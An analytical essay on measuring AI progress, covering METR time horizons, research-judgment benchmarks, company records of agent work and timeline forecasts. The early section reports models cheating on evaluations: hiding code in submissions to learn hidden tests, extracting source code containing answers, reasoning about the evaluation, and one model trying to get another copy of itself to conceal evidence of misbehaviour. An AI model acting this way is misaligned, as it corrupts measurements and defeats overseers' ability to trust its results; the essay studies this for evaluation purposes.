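In the examples so far, the models made honest attempts that fell short of what maintainers wanted. In reward hacking, a model instead gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the check or breaking the rules. This also happens in the over-optimisation described earlier, but here it distorts the measurement as well as the training. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear examples of AI systems trying to cheat on its tasks and getting impossibly high scores.

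In METR's 2025 comparison, the agent had internet access and in several cases found the human author's patch online, so METR excluded those attempts. One of METR's research tasks bans certain standard programming tools, but Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes used them indirectly, in ways the automatic scoring couldn't detect. They report that this didn't meaningfully affect their results.

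By June 2026, a model's measured time horizon could change by more than a factor of 20 depending on how cheating was treated. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

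An evaluator can count a cheating attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds in two attempts, fails in three and cheats in the other five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success and 40% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon all three ways.

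| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Too short if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No data remain for several important long tasks |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range | Too long, because it rewards breaking the rules |

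The shortest and longest estimates are more than four doublings apart, or over 16 months of progress at the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Cheating on a few tasks can have a large effect on the horizon because so few tasks determine it. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measurements, counts just 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for models in 2025. It points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had a horizon of only 59 minutes because it solved none lasting two to four hours. A few undetected cheats on those longer tasks would have raised its horizon considerably.

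Undetected cheating exaggerates growth, but if newer models cheat more, counting every cheat as a failure makes growth look slower than it would if they had worked honestly. Cheating also makes it harder to tell whether easy checking gives models an advantage within METR's tasks. A model might cheat on an easily checked task that it could have solved, and the resulting score of zero would make the task look difficult.

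METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol probably wasn't far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but if evaluators use the trend to interpret an uncertain measurement, the measurement isn't independent evidence that the trend has continued.

Clearer instructions and fixes to flawed tests might reduce cheating, since METR believes that a task's wording affects how often models cheat. But a lower rate of detected cheating wouldn't necessarily mean that scores were more reliable, because later models could simply be better at avoiding detection, which would make their measured horizons too long. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about how the evaluation worked, and incidents that OpenAI shared included an attempt to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

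## AI research as a test case: judgment tests and company records

AI researchers write code that a program can check within minutes, but they also make decisions, such as which experiment to run next, that may take months to prove right or wrong. The same models now help with both, often on the same project. Comparing the two leaves fewer rival explanations for any difference than comparing programming with law or design, because the employer, the budget and much of the background knowledge are the same.

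### METR's hard-to-score tasks

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

METR gave later models more work of this kind. Its September tests of Mythos 5.1 included Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which draws on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). METR (2026) used LMCA again for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.

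The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included hard-to-score tasks alongside the checkable ones that the 3.6-month trend is based on. Newsroom America reports that in one of the hard-to-score tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

Evaluation design is a good example of work that a program can check only superficially. Suppose a model proposes a test of whether agents notice errors in their own experiments. A program can confirm that the test runs and produces a score, but a researcher has to judge whether the errors resemble those in real projects, whether an agent could pass by taking a shortcut, and whether METR would learn anything from the result.

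METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That bar is presumably lower than METR's standard for using an evaluation. Models did worse than humans on the philosophical arguments.

A count of zero useful designs can hide steady improvement. Suppose the quality of a model's designs follows a bell curve. If the average is three standard deviations below the threshold for a useful design, about one design in 740 is useful. If the average rises by one standard deviation, one in 44 is useful, and after another equal rise, one in six. Someone grading 20 designs at each stage would probably find no useful ones at the first two stages and about three at the last, although quality improved equally at both steps.

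The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be turned into a doubling time either. The two grades rank the models but don't show how far apart they are, and a time horizon also requires tasks of many different lengths. Matt Putz of METR likewise expects that trends on such work will remain difficult to establish.

METR's clearest findings still come from tasks with a score. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and on information from Anthropic. The conclusion covers only verifiable tasks, so it leaves open whether judgment improved as much.

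### Designing experiments that have a score

Researchers often use "taste" to mean good judgment in choosing research problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) chose the problems in advance and measured how well models designed experiments and interpreted the results.

The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one graphics chip and reports the result. The model then proposes another experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed. Because every model uses the same coding agent, a model can't do better simply by being a better programmer. The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts.

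Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts had the same coding agent and limits as the models, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

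The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time, for the same score

If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed about 17 hours to match 40 hours of the best expert's work. A model run cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123, including salary.

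The best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This looks like METR's trend for checkable tasks, but the similarity means little because the multiplier isn't a time horizon. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores of models and experts, ignoring how long each took. By that measure, the models' results doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

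The same runs can produce such different growth rates because progress slows late in a run. Suppose an expert has 95% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours for the last 5%. A model that scores 5% more than the expert at every point reaches the expert's final score in about 20 hours. Its multiplier is 2 because the expert took 40 hours, even though its scores are only 5% higher.

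#### Hiding the score

In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested what happened when the model couldn't see its score. They told the model that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it, and removed the data it would normally use to check its work.

| Model | Multiplier with the score available | Multiplier with the score hidden | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |
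| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |

Hiding the score roughly halved the multiplier, which equals a delay of about three months at the recent rate of improvement. Between the two models, the multiplier grew eightfold with the score available and about 9.5-fold with it hidden, so hiding the score didn't slow its growth.

The result is very uncertain because it comes from two models and four tasks. The confidence intervals for the remaining share run from 13% to 110% for Opus 4.5 and from 19% to 104% for Opus 5.0. The experts could also see their scores, so the table understates how well the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

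The gap might not grow if newer models are better at building their own tests, because not being given one may then hold them back less. Both models built tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about what the hidden test contained.

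However, this experiment changed only what the model could see during the task, so a developer could still score the finished work automatically and train on it. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes.

The models were also weak at judging evidence. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated an experiment, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. If repeating a training run changes the score by two points, a one-point gain from a new method may be luck, and a model that accepts it can spend hours building on a method that doesn't help.

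Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 AI submissions, and none contained an important component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so a lack of original ideas doesn't distinguish the models from the experts in this test. Most of the experts combined known methods, and only 8% changed a method's structure. Progress on TasteVal could therefore slow if further gains come to depend on new ideas, and that slowdown couldn't be predicted from the experts' scores.

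### Judging proposals that have no score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well a model judges research proposals before any experiment is run. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, stated their confidence, and discussed their disagreements before revising their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers' preferences were strong and consistent. The model has to choose which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

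Claude Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 77% that Baig and colleagues estimate for another human researcher. The test had only 92 pairs, so the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points either way. Fable 5 was therefore clearly worse than a human researcher and barely distinguishable from guessing.

Disagreement among the researchers doesn't explain the difference. Suppose a researcher and the official label each identify the better proposal 87% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both would be right in 76% of cases and both wrong in nearly 2%, so they would agree about 77% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a model that agrees with the labels 60% of the time would identify the better proposal about 64% of the time, far below the researcher's 87%.

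The labels are opinions about projects that nobody has carried out. Experienced researchers may share blind spots, and a model without them would lose marks for disagreeing. One commenter on the *TASTE* post also doubted that the judges had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The human score also has an advantage, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which confident people agreed. They had no way to include pairs on which people were unsure but a model might have been right.

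### Do measurable outcomes explain the difference?

The two tests appear to give opposite answers about whether AI has good research judgment.

| | TasteVal | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which experiment to run next on a fixed problem | Which of two research proposals is better |
| Feedback | A score after each experiment | None |
| Standard | How well the final result works | The preferences of experienced researchers |
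| Best result | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt | 60% agreement, compared with 77% for people |

When Opus 5.0 couldn't see its score on TasteVal, it was still about half as efficient as the best experts, who could see theirs. If measurable outcomes were the whole explanation, models should have done very badly without the score. Losing the score makes a model that beats experts much worse, but apparently doesn't reduce it to doing little better than guessing.

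Another of Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments suggests that feedback helps models separately from easy checking. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. A program could measure every prediction's error exactly, so the outcomes were as easy to check as in the main test, but the models had only one chance at each prediction and couldn't learn from the result. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from simply repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If progress since GPT-4 Turbo continues along the same curve, models won't close 90% of the gap until about October 2030.

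A model can do well on TasteVal without being good at predicting which ideas will work. If only one in ten of its ideas works, it can try ten, keep the one that raises the score and build on that. In TASTE, the same model has to pick the better of two proposals without trying either. Work that is easy to check can therefore make up for a model's poor judgment during the task, as well as help a developer train the model beforehand.

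The tests also differ in subject. TasteVal is about getting better results on defined machine learning problems, which have a large literature. Many AI safety questions are about future systems, and people disagree about what would count as an answer. Models might do better at comparing two proposals for training a language model, even with no feedback. Carrying out both proposals in each of a sample of such pairs would show whether models or experts predict the results better, but it would be expensive and wouldn't settle which project was more worth doing.

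### OpenAI's record of delegated work

Tests can include only a small part of what researchers do. Records from AI companies cover a much larger range of real work, although the companies choose what to measure and publish.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI judges the tasks that its researchers give to coding agents. An AI classifier examines each session, estimates how long the task would have taken a person and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. It counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

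In November, OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), on where the agents' performance remains uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

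In seven months, the odds of success grew 2.9-fold for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones. If the slope of 0.86 used earlier for METR's software tasks applies here, the time horizon would have doubled every 3.3 to 4 months, close to METR's benchmark trend. Agents are improving quickly at this work, though they still fail to complete most of it alone.

Agents can sometimes complete a task with human help when they can't complete it alone. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. If the same was true in March, when agents completed 13% of these tasks alone, they completed more than 26% when people could intervene.

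#### Are the successful tasks the easily checked ones?

Agents had an estimated success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second figure as failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks, though agents may have completed some of that 75% with a person's help.

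A simple theory of checking would predict the reverse. A program can test much of the serving code by sending the same questions through the old and new versions, comparing the answers and timing both. It is harder to tell whether an agent monitored a training run well. If the agent reports no problems, a person may have to search the records to find out whether it missed one.

Monitoring may also look easier than it is. If nothing goes wrong in four out of five tasks, an agent that always reports a healthy run is right 80% of the time. The rates at which agents notice real faults and raise false alarms would be more useful than overall accuracy.

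Serving code has other difficulties that tests don't remove. It has to work with a company's private systems, which public training data doesn't cover, and a small mistake can slow down or break a service that many people use. Researchers may therefore step in sooner than they would on a throwaway experiment, which would lower the share of tasks the agent completes without intervention. Serving tasks may also be longer on average. Comparing two kinds of work at opposite ends of the range can't separate these explanations, but it shows that being easy to check isn't enough to make a task easy for an agent.

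The records also leave out much of the hard-to-verify work. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers between January and August. When an agent helps choose a research direction, the classifier is unlikely to find a clear outcome, so the session will probably be left out of the statistics. If 60 of 100 tasks had clear outcomes and agents completed 46% of those, the success rate on all 100 could be anything from 28% to 68%, depending on how agents did on the other 40.

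### Are real task horizons tens of times shorter?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that company records contradict forecasts based on benchmarks. He combines OpenAI's data with figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon and compares both with benchmark horizons at 80% success. He estimated these horizons by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

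For models of the same ability, Naam finds that the benchmark estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also estimates that the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. Benchmarks mostly leave this out because a program has to mark each task as a success or failure. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own models. Newsroom America says they do less well on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to verify.

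The ratio of 133 depends on a very high benchmark estimate. The longest 50% horizon in Kinniment and colleagues' November update was 27 hours. With a slope of 0.86, that corresponds to an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's ratio of 33, which compares models of the same ability, is therefore closer to METR's own measurements. This comparison also reduces the problem that the best model may belong to Anthropic, a company for which Naam has little or no comparable internal data.

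#### Impossible tasks

One objection Naam discusses is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to improve a result that is already as good as it can be. METR's tasks rarely have this problem, because people have completed most of them.

Impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible at every length. To complete 80% of all tasks, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones, which raises the required odds of success from 4:1 to 16:1. With a slope of 0.86, its 80% horizon falls to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, while its 50% horizon falls by only about a third. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible at every length, even an agent that completes every possible task has no 80% horizon.

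The 15% share is only an example. OpenAI or Google could measure the real share by asking skilled people to attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed.

#### Estimated durations

METR timed people on many of its tasks, while OpenAI's classifier estimates how long each task would take. ErnestScribbler tested a systematic timing error that changed METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size can't explain a 33-fold gap.

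The choice of whose time to use could matter more. METR usually times people who are new to a project, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an OpenAI researcher would need, a task it counts as 12 minutes might take a newcomer 1 to 3.5 hours. Adjusting fivefold for familiarity and another fivefold for impossible tasks would remove most of a 33-fold gap. Neither adjustment has been measured for OpenAI's tasks, so the gap could also be mostly real.

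Random errors in the estimates would also shorten the 80% horizon, because they flatten the success curve, so agents would reach 80% only on much shorter tasks.

#### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark forecasts predicted. Whether the gap is widening matters more for forecasts than its size on one date. Fitting METR's success curve to the two sets of EconoTimes figures, using the geometric midpoint of each range, shows how much the answer depends on the success rate chosen.

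| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | Odds up 2.9-fold |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | Odds up 3.6-fold |
| Slope of the curve | 1.0 | 0.66 | Flatter |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | Doubling every 5 months |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | Doubling every 19 months |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. Both horizons come from the same data, but one doubles almost four times as fast as the other. Agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so the curve flattened and the point where it reaches 80% hardly moved.

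The growth of the 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small errors, because the curve has to extend from tasks of several hours down to ones of a few minutes. If agents had completed 31% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would be 32 minutes instead of 16, even though they had done slightly worse. Success rates on tasks of under an hour would give a much better estimate.

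As agents improve, people are likely to give them harder jobs of the same length, which could make growth in task horizons look slower at any success rate. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly give agents higher-level and longer tasks. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users now reach $23,000.

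Suppose that in March researchers delegated only routine two-to-four-hour jobs, and agents completed 23% of them. By October, agents complete 60% of the routine jobs, but half the delegated jobs are now of a harder kind, and agents complete 32% of those. The overall rate is 46%, as OpenAI found. With a slope of 0.86, the horizon would appear to double every four months, although it doubled every 2.6 months on the routine jobs.

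Company records can also overstate what agents can do. If researchers do the work themselves when they expect an agent to get it wrong, the records exclude many of the hardest tasks, and the horizon for research as a whole is shorter than the one OpenAI measured. To tell whether agents have improved or have been given different tasks, a company would have to save a fixed set of real tasks and give it to each new model.

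## What the gap does to timeline forecasts

To turn a horizon trend into a date, a forecaster needs today's horizon, its doubling time, and the length of task that counts as reaching the milestone. If h is today's horizon, H is the required length and d is the doubling time, then:

months to wait = d × log₂(H / h)

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the longest horizon of public models is 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that it doubles every 3.6 months. Suppose the milestone is completing a 167-hour task, about one working month, half the time. That is 6.2 times the present horizon, or 2.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 6.2). At that rate, models would reach the milestone in about 9.5 months, in September 2027.

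Suppose the horizon for hard-to-verify work is 50 times shorter, or about 32 minutes. METR found a ratio of that size between software and computer use, but nobody has measured it for hard-to-verify work in general, so it is only an illustration here. The table shows the wait in months from November 2026 under several assumptions. The 2.5-month doubling time in the last row is invented to show what would happen if hard-to-verify work were catching up.

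| Assumption | Horizon now | Doubling time (months) | Wait for a one-month task (167 hours) | Wait for a one-year task (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable work | 27 hours | 3.6 | 9.5 | 22 |
| Growth gap only | 27 hours | 7 | 18 | 43 |
| Level gap only | 32 minutes | 3.6 | 30 | 43 |
| Both gaps | 32 minutes | 7 | 58 | 83 |
| Level gap, catching up | 32 minutes | 2.5 | 21 | 30 |

The fiftyfold level gap adds 20 months to every date, because it takes 5.6 extra doublings at 3.6 months each.

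The delay from the growth gap rises with the number of doublings left, from 9 months for the one-month task to 21 months for the one-year task. For the one-year task, the growth gap adds about as much delay as the level gap, and for longer tasks it adds more. In the catch-up case, the delay shrinks from 11 months to 7, though the two horizons wouldn't meet for almost four years.

### How big a level gap to assume

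Estimates of the level gap differ enough to move a forecast date by more than a year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a delay of four to six months. Naam's ratio for real work at OpenAI, which is 33-fold at an 80% success rate, would mean a delay of 18 months.

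The Redwood Research post also describes a gap in the other direction. On software tasks that are especially easy to verify with few resources, it estimates a horizon around 20 times as long as METR's, which is a lead of 16 months. Its author had expected the horizon to be about four times as long. METR's tasks therefore mix very checkable work with less checkable work, and a forecaster who treats METR's horizon as the horizon for "checkable tasks" may underestimate the horizon for those that are easiest to check.

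Requiring more reliable work also delays the forecast date. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, requiring 80% success adds 8 months. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, calculated that requiring 99% success would make the horizon about 100 times shorter, which adds 24 months at the present pace. Ho cautions that data at such high success rates are too sparse to trust that figure.

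Ho also repeats a warning from the researcher Tamay Besiroglu about choosing the wrong field. Someone who measured time horizons on chess in the early 1990s would have found that computers already had horizons of hours or days. Chess is about as easy to check as any activity, and its horizon would have been useless for predicting when computers could write a legal brief.

Ho trusts METR's doubling time more than its horizon lengths, which implies that the gap is mainly in how long the horizons are rather than how fast they grow. In the comments on Ho's essay, Thomas Kwa likewise predicted that tasks closer to real economic value would be harder by a constant factor, but that AI would improve at them at similar rates. Another commenter expected slower improvement on those tasks.

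### The slowest part of a job

AI can take over a whole job only when it can do every part of it. The date for the job is therefore the latest of the dates for its parts, and averaging the parts' horizons gives the wrong date.

A research job might have three necessary parts, each of which requires month-long tasks. Based on the table's figures, AI might be able to write the code after 9.5 months, analyse the experiments after 18 months and choose the next research direction after 58 months. The whole job would then take 58 months to automate. Faster progress in coding wouldn't change that date, but a doubling time of 3.6 months for choosing directions would bring it forward by more than two years.

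Slow parts also limit how much AI can speed up a job before it automates it. If a share s of the work goes k times faster and the rest doesn't change, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

When AI does 80% of the work instantly, the whole job goes only five times as fast, because people still have to do the other 20%.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have grown eightfold. Kwa (2026) applied several economic models to the figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

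One reply to the bottleneck argument is that people can redesign the job to need less judgement. A company that can't tell which of ten advertisements will work can run all ten for a day and count the sales. It needed judgement to choose between them only because testing them all used to cost too much. In research, cheap experiments can replace some foresight in the same way, as the *TasteVal* results suggested.

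Trying many options and keeping the one that works is practical only where trials take few resources and failures do little harm. A drug company can't give ten untested compounds to patients and keep the one that cures them. Splitting a job into small checkable pieces also creates new work. Ho points out that an AI able to do every one-second task could, in theory, automate the entire economy. In practice, each piece depends on the others, and it is hard to tell which piece caused a failure. Even writing an ordinary email can require knowing what two people said at lunch and what the sender wants from the relationship. A company could record every conversation to supply that context, but it would have to address security, privacy and employees' objections.

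### When AI speeds up AI research

A second reply is that AI may speed up AI research enough to make task horizons grow faster in every field, including the slow ones. AI could do this before it is good at hard-to-verify work, because it only needs to help researchers find better training methods, which then improve models at everything.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence that such a speed-up has begun. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 wouldn't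 have surprised them. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

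METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would need to judge whether slow parts of research will hold back the rest. Even full publication might not settle the question, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

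In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Brinsa describes a large difference between the speed-up individual researchers report and the company's overall speed-up. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's progress had only doubled in speed. If 55% of the work went 12 times faster and the rest didn't change, the formula above would give a speed-up of two. The polls are very loose evidence, but one would expect this difference if slow parts of the work were limiting progress.

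The assessment also provides little information about the gap, because it covers well-specified tasks. A company could make twice as much progress on those tasks without its models improving any faster at choosing research directions.

Halving the waits in the table to allow for the acceleration would count some of AI's help twice, because Kinniment and colleagues measured the 3.6-month doubling time when AI was already helping with research. METR's horizon had been doubling about every four months since 2024, and if progress in general had become twice as fast, that would have fallen to about two months. It may not have fallen that far because Anthropic's best models were unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that only the internal models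 rule this out.

Further acceleration would matter more for hard-to-verify work, because that work has more doublings left. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The wait until AI can do a one-month task then falls from 9.5 to 8.7 months for checkable work. For hard-to-verify work, it falls from 30 to 21 months with only the level gap, and from 58 to 41 months with both gaps. Checkable work would go through infinitely many doublings within 36 months, so a small change in the assumed acceleration can greatly change long-range forecasts.

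### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has gradually moved away from time horizons. In April its milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the 80% horizon this required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

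In the worked example, the 80% horizon is about 5.4 hours. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon will reach a one-year task in 31 months and a three-year task in 36 months. Two forecasters whose milestones differ threefold in length would therefore differ by less than six months on the date. With a doubling time of seven months, they would differ by 11 months.

By August the group thought the method had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to rise from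 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This method avoids choosing a horizon, but its inputs rely partly on Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work.

METR's assessment then changed the group's forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), all the forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

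Their case also rests on evidence other than tests of checkable coding. One of their models extrapolates research taste in line with the recent rate of AI progress and puts the milestone in July or September 2027. Extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is done by AI point to late 2027. These simple methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates earlier.

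Even the most aggressive version of the group's full model had given less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that the group inferred from METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, and the median date moved to February 2027. Those futures were rare in the original model, and most of them already had AI with unusually good research taste. If the model was wrong for some other reason, selecting those futures could make the forecast worse. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

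In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the next step, from automating AI research to automating everything else. People who expect this step to take a long time usually argue that other fields will need data that AI companies don't have, and METR's assessment contains no evidence about that. Tadepalli also thinks extra computing power for experiments, rather than for training runs, is a likely cause of the acceleration, which would mean AI contributed less to it.

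In the worked example, the forecast for white-collar work requires a 32-minute horizon to grow to a working year by the end of 2027, which means doubling about every five weeks. The forecast is therefore plausible only if AI greatly speeds up its own development or if the level gap is much smaller than fiftyfold.

### Patel and Erdil

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

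Patel accepts that AI progress is uneven, but argues that AI research is one of the fields that suit it. In mathematics, inventing a field such as topology matters more than settling many conjectures. In AI research, a method that makes training more efficient is valuable even if nobody can explain why it works, and a company can measure the efficiency. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without showing much ability to ask deep questions, and Patel thinks similar persistence would achieve a lot in machine learning.

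Narrow skill at AI research can have broad effects. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that current AI is worse than humans at almost everything, but that better learning methods tend to work everywhere. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

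In a reply that Patel discusses, Cindy Wu argues that someone has to define a metric before an AI can improve it, and that turning a vague goal into a measure that can't be gamed is most of the work. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters a new video game. His answer is convincing for improvements to training in general, but less so for skills such as management, where a model could improve on every one of these measures and still give poor advice. The rubric experiments described earlier show how easily a score can stop reflecting the quality it is meant to measure.

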